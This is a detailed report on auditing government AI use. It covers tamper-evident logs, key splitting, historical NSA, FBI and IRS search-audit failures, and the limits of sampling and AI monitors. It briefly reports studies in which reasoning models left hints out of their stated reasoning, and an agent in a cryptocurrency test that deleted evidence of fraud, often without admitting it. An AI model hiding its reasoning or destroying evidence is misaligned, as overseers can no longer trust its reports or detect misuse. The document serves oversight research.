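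Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is weak evidence of why they acted. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may do better, but readers can't tell from the text alone what a model left out.

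Similarly, the agent in Rivasseau's cryptocurrency test deleted evidence in 105 runs, and in 20 of them it wrote nothing that acknowledged the fraud or the violence. A reviewer who searched only the agent's reasoning for signs of trouble would have missed nearly a fifth of the deletions, whereas a log of tool calls would have contained all of them. The agency should still keep the reasoning, since an admission is a useful lead, but it should not clear anyone because the reasoning looks innocent.

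### How much there is to store

Suppose one million people each have 20 exchanges a day with a model, and each exchange takes 8 kilobytes, or a little over 1,000 words:

> 1,000,000 × 20 × 8 kilobytes = 160 gigabytes a day
> 160 gigabytes × 365 = about 58 terabytes a year

Three 20-terabyte hard drives would hold a year of these logs, not counting backup copies. This example assumes 20 million prompts a day, and actual use has been much lighter. GenAI.mil's users wrote tens of millions of prompts in the platform's first five months.

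Agents increase log volume because they read so many documents. If a task takes 50 tool calls and each returns 100 kilobytes of documents, the full record is 5 megabytes, or 625 times the size of an ordinary exchange. If one exchange in ten became a task like that, the agency would add 10 terabytes of logs a day, or more than 3,600 a year.

It can avoid most of this by storing each document once. The log entry for each tool call then needs only the query, the time and a pointer to the exact version of the document the call returned. At one kilobyte a call, the same tasks would add 100 gigabytes a day. But pointers work only while the database keeps its old versions. If a clerk corrects a toll record in November, a reviewer who follows October's pointer may find the corrected record or no record at all.

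### Making alterations detectable

The basic tool is a hash function, which calculates a fingerprint of a file, like the one used to check that the approved model is running. SHA-256, a common US standard, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If the agency stores a hash beside each record, a reviewer can recalculate the hash to see whether the record has changed. But an administrator who alters the record can also replace its hash.

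In a chained log, the system calculates each new hash from the new record and the previous hash. Someone who alters record 500 must therefore recalculate hash 500 and every later hash to hide the change. A computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second can do this for a day's 160 gigabytes of records in under six minutes, so chaining reveals the change only if someone else already has a copy of a later hash.

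Checking one record in a chain can also mean reading millions of others. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. With four records, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

1. The system hashes each record separately.
2. It hashes A's and B's hashes together, and does the same with C's and D's.
3. It hashes those two results together. The final hash is called the root, and it changes if anyone alters any of the four records.
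4. To prove that C belongs in the log, the agency gives the reviewer C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. She hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, combines that with the hash for A and B, and compares what she gets with the root.

She needed two extra hashes and never saw A, B or D. Each time the log doubles, the proof grows by one hash. Twenty-four hashes are enough for 16.8 million records and 25 for 33.6 million, so proving one record among a day's 20 million takes about 25 hashes, or 800 bytes at 32 bytes each.

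The root protects the log only if the agency cannot change every copy of the root. The system could send each new root to the inspector general, a court and a committee of Congress. If an administrator later alters a record, the tree will no longer produce the root that those recipients hold. A year of daily roots takes up less than 12 kilobytes. Since a root reveals nothing about what people typed, an agency should find it easier to release from a classified network than the records themselves. An administrator can still rewrite, undetected, anything recorded since the last root was sent, so sending one every minute is safer than sending one a day.

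Hashes can show that a record has changed, but restoring it requires a full copy. Backup tapes preserved the Iran-Contra messages, but investigators had no such copy of the CIA's interrogation videos. A tamper-evident log also preserves false entries, such as the case number of a sham inquiry, and it cannot show events that nobody logged.

### Who can switch logging off

The National Archives, which oversees federal records, notes that some AI products let users turn their own audit trail on and off. That suits someone keeping a log for personal use, but the agency needs a second log that the user cannot access.

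Administrators can usually stop or redirect a log, and whoever owns the agency's cloud account may be able to do so without the other administrators knowing. A widely reported allegation of this kind concerns the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions. It involves ordinary case files rather than an AI system.

In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked in the National Labor Relations Board's IT department, sent Congress a sworn declaration about staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team. The declaration is attached to Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). In it, Berulis says that an assistant chief information officer called him on 3 March and passed on instructions to give DOGE staff the highest level of account and to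 keep no logs or records of the accounts created for them. Berulis therefore knows of the instructions only second-hand. NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) describes the logging instruction more broadly, as a request not to log the team's activities.

Berulis writes that about two days later he found a network monitoring tool switched off and a large block of records missing. He and his colleagues could not get logs for that period. He also saw roughly 10 gigabytes of data leave, but could not identify the files or who had taken them.

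The declaration explains how the holder of an owner-level account could hide its use. The account controls the agency's whole cloud environment, including its logs, so the holder can restrict who sees the logs, send them elsewhere or, in some applications, remove them. Berulis compares this to owning an office building, along with its sign-in sheets and security cameras. He could get his own highest role for an hour at most, and had to give a reason and get approval each time.

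The NLRB denied that DOGE had asked for or been given access, and said its own investigation had found no breach. In a statement to NPR, the White House called the team "extremely public and transparent" and did not address the logs.

Later inquiries have established little about what happened in March 2025. That May, FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach* reported that the NLRB's inspector general had opened an investigation. The investigation was still open in July 2026, according to a Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026).

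*National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, covers a later period, from 16 April to 25 July 2025, when two DOGE staff were formally assigned to the agency. They asked for access to seven personnel systems but never collected their laptops, and GAO found no sign-ins. The report left out March to avoid overlapping with the inspector general's work. NLRB officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, which contradicts Berulis's account of a visit in early March.

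The NLRB deleted the two employees' accounts on individual systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to see those systems. GAO reported that it could not verify what level of access the accounts had. Wired drew the broader conclusion that the records of what DOGE staff had opened were gone. The main network accounts survived, and GAO checked their sign-in logs. Still, an auditor who cannot see what an account was allowed to do has to rely on the agency's description.

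Berulis may be right, or the gaps may have an innocent cause. He writes that the agency lacked good tools for detecting insiders and had too many generic administrator accounts that nobody audited. If the logs are missing, the DOGE staff cannot use them to clear themselves either. *House Democrat Urges Labor Agencies To Preserve Records* (Morse, 2026) reports that on 4 November 2026 a senior House Democrat urged the NLRB and other agencies to keep their records and warned of criminal penalties for unlawful destruction.

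Officials can also avoid a log by using a system it doesn't cover. In a lawsuit over staff cuts at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, unions say that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security did agency business in Signal chats set to delete automatically. According to Law & Crime's *DOJ lawyers were 'willfully blind' to or 'knowingly' hid discovery violations*, the unions say in a filing that government lawyers conceded officials should have kept the messages, but called the loss grossly negligent at most. An agency's AI log will likewise not contain a prompt that an official types into a private account on her own phone.

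### Finding what is missing

An agency can have the server running the model hold back each reply until a separate log service confirms that it has stored the log entry. If the log service fails, users get no replies, which is acceptable for a search of records about Americans but not for a unit planning an evacuation. For urgent work, the server could reply at once, store the log entries locally and forward them when the connection returns.

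The system should also number its records consecutively and add an entry every minute, even when nobody is using it. Reviewers can then investigate wherever a number is missing or a minute has no entry.

These measures don't help if someone uses the model by a route that isn't logged, so the reviewer needs a count from another source. The cloud operator may bill for each exchange, and databases keep their own logs. If the operator bills for 20,000,412 exchanges and the log holds 19,998,900, the agency has 1,512 to explain. Some may be failed requests or tests, but the agency should be able to show which. Berulis found one of his clues this way when the NLRB's cloud bill grew by 8% in a month although the report listed no new resources. He suspected that someone had created something expensive and quickly removed it.

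An inspector general can also run a few test searches without warning and check whether they turn up in the log.

### What the rules require

NIST's catalogue of security controls includes a group for audit logs. Each record has to include what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. These requirements cover perhaps half of the ten fields and leave out the user's purpose and the model's instructions. The standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do the most damage adds cryptographic protection and a copy of the log on a physically separate system. The catalogue also has a control requiring two people to approve deleting a log, but none of NIST's standard sets includes it, so an agency has to choose to add it.

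In 2021, OMB memorandum M-21-31 required civilian agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cold storage. OMB's director, Russell Vought, cancelled it on 22 May 2026. Vought (2026) argues in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Under the new memorandum, M-26-14, agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

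M-26-14 grades each system from Level 0 to Level 4. Level 3 requires regular hashing of logs, and Level 4 also requires two approvals before anyone disposes of a log. Agencies must reach Level 3 within 320 days after the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes a technical guide, which was due by 20 August. The memorandum elsewhere calls six months of searchable logs the baseline, but Level 3 requires only three months, and only Level 4 requires the full six.

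The larger problem for AI oversight is that Vought wrote the memorandum to catch hackers. Agencies must log who accessed, changed or destroyed data and who changed permissions. Those records would help in the analyst's case, but nothing requires agencies to keep prompts, outputs or stated purposes. The memorandum also excludes national security systems and certain Pentagon and intelligence systems, so it probably would not cover the analyst's office.

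Federal records law is broader, but it does not automatically protect AI logs. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), dated 21 August, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt is likely to be a record if the agency saves it in its own system and someone circulates it or uses it for official purposes beyond personal convenience. An output is likely to be a record if the agency saves it and uses it for official business. An agency may destroy records only under a schedule that the Archives has approved, but it can dispose of other material without one.

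Keeping an audit trail does not by itself make it a record. In an example from the National Archives, a security department suspects an employee of misusing an AI platform, and the log of her activity becomes a record when the department captures it and uses it to investigate.

This leaves the log least protected before anyone is suspicious, which is when a guilty official would most want to delete it. If the analyst's commander had her office's log erased in October, and the inspector general first heard of the profile in December, the commander could argue that he had destroyed nothing the Federal Records Act covered. An agency can make that argument much harder to defend by setting a written retention period for AI logs in advance, in a directive or a contract, because the guidance says that material an agency needs to keep for legal or business reasons should count as a record.

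The guidance also treats unmodified commercial software such as ChatGPT as a non-record, so it does not require an agency to preserve the model version that produced a disputed answer. A model that the agency has significantly modified may count as a record.

Local governments can be stricter. King County, Washington, tells its staff that both prompts and outputs relating to county business are public records, with retention periods that depend on their content.

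### The danger of a complete log

A foreign intelligence service would learn a lot from a year of military prompts, including what officers were planning and what they did not know. A full log also repeats any breach of privacy it records. The port worker's illness now appears in the log as well as in the analyst's draft, so anyone who reads the log will learn about it.

The agency's leaders could also misuse the log by searching it for employees who had asked a model how to report misconduct or contact a journalist. Staff who fear this may use private accounts instead of the official system for sensitive questions, which would leave the agency with less evidence than a more limited log would have provided.

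Encryption, the usual safeguard, protects the log from a thief who copies the disks, but not from an official who holds the key. The agency can therefore split the key so that no one person can read the log. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the number at which a line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7, the system might choose the line y = 7 + 4x and give three officials one point each: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. One official alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, but the principle is the same.

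The choice of officials who hold the shares matters more than the mathematics. If the security office and the civil liberties office each hold a share, the agency head can order both to open the log. If the security office, the inspector general and a court hold the shares, any two will include someone the agency head doesn't fully control. Opening the log then takes longer, so the agency could leave the user, the time and the number of people searched readable for daily monitoring, and encrypt only the prompts, the retrieved data and the outputs. If the agency hashes records after encrypting them, a reviewer can check the log for tampering without reading it.

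Deleting old log text after a set period reduces the harm from a theft. An agency that uses a Merkle tree can delete a record's text, keep its hash and still prove that the other records are intact. But misuse tends to emerge slowly. Ten of the eleven historical cases of intelligence services acting outside their orders took two years or more to come out, so a log kept for only the year that OMB requires would usually have been deleted by then.

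A reasonable compromise is to keep different records for different periods. The agency could delete the text of ordinary exchanges, such as travel paperwork and drafting, after one year. If a search returned information about a US person, the agency could keep the full record for seven years. Software can sort most records by the databases the model searched. It will misfile some, such as when an analyst pastes a citizen's file into what looks like a drafting request, so someone should check a sample of the text before the agency deletes it.

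## What audits of government databases have caught and missed

US agencies logged searches of sensitive databases long before they had frontier models, and courts and inspectors general have published much of what went wrong. People or software broke the rules at the NSA, the FBI and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) while all three agencies kept logs. Their experience gives some idea of what an agency can expect from logging its use of AI.

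### The NSA's alert list

In May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which approves surveillance requests in secret, began letting the NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. The NSA could search them for a phone number only if someone could state facts connecting the number with a terrorist group, a standard called "reasonable articulable suspicion". The court's orders also required the NSA to log each person's use of the records.

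Every day, though, NSA software compared the incoming records with an alert list of numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, but only 1,935 (about 11%) had met the court's standard. The software checked the other numbers against the call records too, although NSA procedures barred analysts from searching further on a match until the number met the standard.

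Justice Department lawyers learned how the alert list worked by discussing it at a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009. They emailed the same day to check that they had understood it, and the department reported the problem to the court the following week. By then the comparisons had been running for more than two and a half years.

In March 2009 Judge Reggie Walton found that the NSA had compared the records with thousands of unapproved numbers every day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, this contradicted sworn statements by several executive branch officials. The NSA said its staff had thought the standard applied only to archived records, not to those still arriving. Walton said this explanation strained credulity. The NSA also told him that no one person had understood the whole technical system. An audit of analysts' searches would not have exposed the practice,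 because software ran the comparisons without an analyst and the agency did not consider them searches.

The FISC's *Primary Order BR 09-09* (2009), issued in July, then took the decision away from the NSA by requiring it to justify each number to the court before searching it. In an emergency the agency could search first, but by 5 p.m. on the next business day it had to tell the court the number, the facts behind the suspicion and the immediate threat.

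### NSA staff who looked up their partners

A letter from the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) to Senator Charles Grassley describes 12 cases since January 2003 in which staff deliberately misused systems for intercepting communications. Staff needed an official purpose to use these systems, but in most of the cases they targeted a partner, a former partner or an acquaintance. In one case, a staff member searched a country's phone numbers to help him learn its language.

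Five of the 12 cases came to light because the employee admitted the misuse, three of them in connection with a polygraph test. Another emerged when a woman told a colleague she suspected that the man she was sleeping with was listening to her calls. Audits found four. The Center for Public Integrity credited an audit or other internal check with only two, but the letter mentions an audit in all four. The letter does not explain how the agencies discovered the remaining two cases.

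When audits caught misuse, they caught it quickly. One service member searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and reviewers found the searches four days later. In contrast, one employee admitted in 2011 to a search he had made in 2004, and the man whose lover became suspicious had been intercepting women's calls for about five years.

All four cases that audits found involved searches. In five other cases, employees had told the system to start intercepting someone, and the letter does not say that an audit found any of those. There are too few cases to explain the difference. Reviewers may have checked searches more closely than requests for new interception, or a foreign lover's phone number may have looked like an ordinary target.

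Access controls helped in one case. The employee who confessed in 2011 had entered his home number and the number of his girlfriend, a foreign national. The system blocked the search on his home number because it belonged to a US person, but it ran the search on hers.

Seven of the nine civilians resigned or retired before the agency disciplined them. Agencies referred at least six of the 12 cases to the Justice Department, but the letter reports no prosecutions.

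Half of the NSA's twelve known cases surfaced through an admission or a complaint, so there were probably others that nobody confessed to or noticed. Twelve in about ten years seems very few for an agency of that size.

### FBI searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person, with help from US companies such as email providers. The government also collects messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners. The FBI receives some of this data, and its staff can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address. The person searching has to be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and avoid retrieving more than necessary.

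The main reviewers are lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD), outside the FBI. They check the FBI's search logs and report violations to the FISC and Congress. The fullest public account of their findings is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered. The review relies on NSD's decisions about which searches broke the rules, without re-examining them.

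NSD found few problems in the early years, but violations increased from about 2016. In 2018 the FISC ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as staff were applying them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Unlike the CIA and the NSA, the FBI did not require staff to write down why they were searching for an American. NSD could therefore see the searches but had trouble judging whether they were justified. In 2019 the FBI began requiring a reason, which staff could choose from a menu of common scenarios.

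Serious violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 NSD reported that FBI staff had searched, without adequate grounds, for people arrested in connection with the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021, more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, and members of Congress. In 2021 NSD also found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches. Over 90% were searches for Americans labelled as searches for foreigners, which meant they could escape the extra rules that protect Americans.

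The FBI's software made these violations easy. It searched the Section 702 data automatically unless the user excluded it, so some staff did not know they were searching it. It also let one person run thousands of names in a batch with a single justification. Reviewers caught many of these searches, but only after the FBI had run them.

### What the FBI changed from 2021

| Change | When | What happened afterwards |
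|---|---|---|
| The software leaves out Section 702 data unless the user adds it | June and August 2021 | Searches for Americans fell sharply within months |
| A lawyer approves batch searches | June 2021 for 100 or more searches; September 2023 for every batch | NSD found tens of thousands of violations from batches in 2019–2021; since September 2023, two batch searches have failed the legal standard |
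| Staff write the reason in their own words | Autumn 2021 | The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and was under 1% in the year to April 2025 |
| Senior officials or lawyers approve searches about politicians, journalists and religious figures | March 2022 | NSD found none that failed the legal standard in the year to April 2025, though nine lacked the right approval |
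| Penalties increase with repeated negligence | June 2023 | By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six |
| A lawyer approves each search for an American, and the Justice Department audits all of them | April 2024 | In the first year, 127 of 9,089 searches broke a rule |

The FBI made so many changes in so few years that nobody can separate their effects precisely, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not attempt to. The rates are also not fully comparable across years, because NSD reviewed only some searches in the earlier years but every search labelled as being for an American in the last year.

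The kind of violation also changed. Of the 127 searches that broke a rule, 68 failed the legal standard, and 37 of those were typing errors. A typing error counts as a violation because the FBI has no grounds to search for whoever the mistyped term belongs to. NSD found only 18 searches in which staff lacked sufficient facts. Another 49 searches met the standard but lacked a lawyer's approval, and nearly half of those happened in the first two months of the new rule.

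FBI staff had found ways around some of the controls. At first they had to write a reason for a search only before opening the results, and some managed to read the results without writing one. In September 2023 the FBI began requiring the reason before a search would run. One employee labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid giving a reason, and was found negligent.

The FISC doubted that picking a ready-made reason from the FBI's original menu satisfied the rules' requirement for a statement of facts. An AI system that makes an analyst choose from an inquiry's approved questions could have the same weakness. Those questions would be more specific than the FBI's ready-made reasons, but the analyst should probably also have to write a sentence about the person she is searching for.

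### How much the fall in searches shows

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes yearly estimates of the FBI's searches of Americans' data. The 2025 figure comes from an FBI letter that The Record obtained and reported on in *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* (2026).

| Twelve months to November | Reported searches for Americans |
|---|---|
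| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 figure is a poor starting point because large batches in a single investigation of foreign hackers caused most of that year's increase. The fall from 2020 to 2022 was still 86%.

Most of that early decline probably came from the new default setting. The FISC compared a three-month period after the change with one earlier in 2021, and said the setting was the "only apparent explanation" for the drop. Many of the searches that stopped were ones staff had never meant to run on this data. Ending them was good for privacy, but it doesn't show that staff had become more careful about whom they searched for.

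The drop of more than 90% in 2024 is harder to explain. Some FBI and NSD officials worried that staff were no longer running searches they should run, and might miss a threat. They blamed the paperwork, repeated questions from two sets of auditors, and fear of punishment, which some staff called "FISA jail". But this was mostly hearsay, since none of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant to do so. No one has studied whether the lost searches would have been useful.

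Search totals are comparable across years only if they are counted the same way. The current figures count each search term once, however often staff use it. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* points out that an earlier method gave up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. Comparing that 200,000 with the 57,094 for 2023 would exaggerate the fall, because the current method gives 119,383 for 2022.

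Supporters of the current system treat the decline as proof that Congress's 2024 reforms work. Just Security argues instead that if the FBI runs only a few thousand of these searches a year, the government can no longer easily claim that requiring warrants would overwhelm the courts. The figures do weaken that claim, but they don't settle whether the reforms work. The count was incomplete, and a low count could reflect either careful staff or timid ones.

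### Searches that the system did not count

An FBI employee who had opened a foreign target's communications could use a filter to list everyone in contact with the target, pick one of them and read only that person's messages. If the person was American, this was in effect a search for an American. But the FBI's main search system did not classify it as one, so it did not prompt the employee for a lawyer's approval or a reason, or record the filter's use.

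NSD learned of the filter in August 2024. Its lawyers have no access to the system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it and have spotted other problems that way. After assessing the filter for several months, NSD concluded that using it was a search under the law, and the FBI switched it off in early 2025. The FBI turned it back on after changing the system to record each use.

NSD thought most of the unrecorded searches would probably have met the legal standard, because each one narrowed a search already under way. That is plausible, but nobody can check it. The filter also makes the published compliance rate less reassuring. In the year to April 2025, 98.6% of reviewed searches for Americans followed the rules, but reviewers saw only searches that the system had recorded and labelled correctly.

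NSD's full audit covers searches that the FBI labels as being for Americans, so it misses searches for Americans that staff wrongly label as being for foreigners. NSD therefore also checked about 11,000 searches with the foreign label and found that 66 of them (0.6%) were for Americans. One user who relied on outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of the 66.

A model could easily reproduce the filter problem. Suppose the analyst lawfully retrieves a foreign shipping firm's emails and then asks the model what one American wrote in them. The model already has the emails, so it makes no new tool call and the database log records no new search. A reviewer who counts only database searches will miss the question. The agency has to count a prompt as a search if it singles out a person, even if the model answers it from material already retrieved.

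The FISC ruled on the subject again on 17 March 2026, and the ruling was still secret in late October. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the New York Times reported that the court ordered the government to rebuild its filters because narrowing results to one American's messages amounts to searching for that person. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the problem affects the CIA and the NSA as well as the FBI. It is unclear whether the ruling covers the filter the FBI changed in 2025.

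Federal law required the government to declassify the ruling or publish a summary by 13 September. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained on 26 October that it had done neither. Meanwhile, FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant". Even if that figure is right for recorded searches, Congress cannot use it to judge the unrecorded ones.

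### Searches under an expired law

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection continues because the court's March order authorised it until 17 March 2027.

In April the House had passed a longer renewal, to April 2029. Its bill would require the intelligence director's office to review every FBI search for an American each month, and anyone who knowingly broke the search rules could face criminal penalties. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. Senator Mark Warner, the Senate intelligence committee's senior Democrat, thought in November that a renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

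The 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit all the FBI's searches for Americans, but that requirement was due to end by 20 April 2026. The department's inspector general had recommended that its National Security Division continue the full review after that, and the FBI said it would keep working with the division on it. Leaving the work to the FBI's own audit office would be risky. In early 2025, the unit that audited these searches had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts empty, and the FBI was moving the office into another division and abolishing its director's position.

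### Tax records

IRS staff may look at a taxpayer's file only for official work. Looking without permission has been a federal crime since 1997, even if the employee tells nobody what the file contains. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, who works outside the IRS, investigates suspicious access.

A user can disguise a search even when the log records it. In the best-known breach, Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, gave news organisations Donald Trump's tax returns and data on thousands of the country's wealthiest people. He pleaded guilty in 2023 to disclosing tax information without permission. According to prosecutors, he used broad search terms to hide whom he was looking for, and uploaded the data to a private website to avoid the controls on large downloads. The public learned of the breach from news stories based on the data.

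A reviewer who looked only for searches naming a famous taxpayer would have missed him. Monitoring data leaving the system might have worked better, but the inspector general later found that some sensitive IRS systems lacked "adequate controls to detect or prevent the unauthorized removal of data" (quoted in the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes).

Tax law is unusual in requiring the IRS to notify a taxpayer when prosecutors charge someone with unlawfully looking at the taxpayer's file and, since 2019, when the agency proposes to discipline an employee for it. The notice comes too late to help detect the breach, but it lets the taxpayer sue. The NSA Office of the Inspector General does not mention anyone telling the people whose calls staff had intercepted.

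### Which features changed behaviour

The FBI's logs alone did not stop improper searches. NSD found and reported them for years, and they declined substantially after the FBI changed what its software let people do. The evidence is clearest for the new default setting and for a lawyer's approval of batch searches. Both act before the search and target a mechanism that had produced thousands of violations at a time.

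Written reasons probably helped too, partly because they make the person searching think about the rule. Since 2023, at least one FBI field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches, including searches for foreigners. Its lawyers told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the work was not an unreasonable burden, and staff liked having proof that someone had approved the search. The office is mid-sized, so a busier one might find the burden heavier.

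The evidence that penalties work is weaker. The FBI introduced them when violations were already falling, and the penalties may have discouraged some proper searches. NSA staff may have had less reason to fear punishment, since most of the civilians in the 2013 letter left before their agency could punish them.

Some misuse stayed hidden because reviewers didn't look at the right records, as with the NSA employee who intercepted women's calls. Other misuse stayed hidden because the log didn't record why someone ran a search, as at the FBI before 2019.

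The alert list and the filter stayed hidden because neither agency counted them as searches, so more auditors reading the same logs would not have found them. The lawyers who did find them worked outside the agency concerned and had to learn how its software behaved. An agency that uses AI agents will have many more automatic steps like the alert list, so it should have outsiders go through the whole system with its engineers and ask which actions leave no record.

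These cases provide little evidence about misuse directed from above. The FBI's most politically sensitive searches now need the Deputy Director's approval, and the 2024 law bars political appointees from approving them. Dan Bongino, who had not been a career FBI employee, became Deputy Director in March 2025. The ban did not apply to him because the FBI classifies the job as a career position. He declined to be interviewed for the 2025 review.

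The FBI also keeps no record of requests that the Deputy Director turns down. Bongino's predecessor, Paul Abbate, said he had refused several, but the FBI could not produce an example. Without a record of refusals, a reviewer cannot tell whether a Deputy Director applies the same standard to searches about both parties. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended recording every request and its outcome, and suggested a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI declined, saying this would take more resources without protecting Americans' privacy any better.

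## Reviewing AI logs and acting on what they show

The Justice Department could check every FBI search labelled as being for an American in the year to April 2025 because there were only 9,089 of them. An agency whose staff have 20 million exchanges a day with a model has to choose which ones people will read. Some agencies do not yet fully review even their ordinary logs. In June 2026 GAO told the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully monitor their cloud systems, including by collecting and reviewing audit logs, as Edwards reported in *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (2026).

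### Samples, flags and complaints

Reviewers can read a random sample of the log, have software flag suspicious entries, or follow up complaints.

Of these, only a random sample lets reviewers estimate how often staff break the rules, because every exchange has the same chance of being in it. It also lets them see ordinary work that nobody thought to worry about, but it is a poor way to catch rare misuse.

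Flagging can catch individual cases, but only the kinds someone described in advance, so a week without flags means only that nothing matched those descriptions.

A complaint can expose misuse that looks proper in the log, for example when a colleague knows that an inquiry is a sham. Complaints are a poor measure of how common misuse is, because they depend on someone noticing the misuse and being willing to report it.

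### Twenty violations in 20 million exchanges

Suppose 20 of the day's 20 million exchanges break a rule, which is one in a million. A reviewer reads 3,000 exchanges at random and finds nothing wrong. If *p* is the true rate of violations, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate she cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

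> (1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%
> 0.1% × 20,000,000 = 20,000 violations a day

Her clean sample is therefore compatible with anything from no violations to about 20,000 a day. It was also almost certain to be clean, because a sample of that size has only a 0.3% chance of including any of the 20 violations. To rule out a rate above one in a million, she would have to read about 3 million exchanges and find nothing.

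Suppose a monitor reads the whole log, catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of proper exchanges. It would catch 18 of the 20 violations but also raise about 20,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 1,100 would be real. Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each would take more than 200 people working full-time, and those people would soon come to expect each new alarm to be false.

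The same monitor becomes useful if it checks only 20,000 sensitive searches, such as searches for US persons, and all 20 violations are among them.

| What the monitor reads | Violations caught | False alarms | Reviewers' time at five minutes an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000,000 exchanges | 18 of 20 | About 20,000 | About 1,670 hours a day |
| 20,000 sensitive searches | 18 of 20 | About 20 | About 3 hours a day |

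The monitor raises fewer false alarms in the second case because it checks fewer proper exchanges, not because it is more accurate. Random sampling also improves, since a sample of 3,000 from the sensitive searches has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 20 violations.

Software can pick out the sensitive searches only if the databases label records about US persons and the analyst has entered an inquiry number and a purpose. Without those fields, the software can't easily distinguish a request for a citizen's profile from the drafting and travel paperwork around it. Entering the number and purpose takes the analyst a minute per search and may feel like bureaucracy to her, but it saves reviewers from looking for her search among 20 million others.

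The narrower search misses anything without the right label. An analyst may paste a citizen's file into what looks like a drafting request, or label an American as a foreigner. She may also ask about one person in material the model retrieved earlier. Uses of the FBI's filter went uncounted in this way. If five of the 20 violations lie outside the sensitive searches, the monitor will never read them, and it will catch an average of 13 or 14 of the other 15.

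A simple random sample of the remaining exchanges would almost certainly miss those five. Reviewers would do better to sample more heavily from exchanges that resemble sensitive searches, such as drafting requests with a long attachment about a named person.

### Using a model to review the log

If each exchange took one minute to read, reviewing a full day's log would take more than 41,000 people. A model can read the whole log and limit how much of it people see. OpenAI uses one of its own models to monitor its internal coding agents, and IT Brief UK reports that humans see only the interactions that appear problematic. The monitor covers more than 99.9% of the traffic.

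High coverage does not mean that the model judges well, and recent tests suggest that a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic.

*PROBE* (2026) compared an AI judge with two human annotators on four policies that require interpretation. The annotators agreed on 207 of 208 cases, so the rules were clear enough for people. Of those 207 cases, the annotators found violations in 20%, while the judge flagged 77%. The judge caught 38 of the 42 real violations but also flagged 121 of the 165 cases that had none.

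*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested a judge on 855 cases of agents that remember earlier work. The judge caught 61 of 62 confidentiality breaches, with 95 false alarms, and 55 of 64 unauthorised actions, with 26 false alarms. It raised only two false alarms in 186 cases based on emails from the energy company Enron, but it often mistook normal professional practice for a violation in invented medical and registrar's records. An agency therefore has to test a monitor in the office where it will be used.

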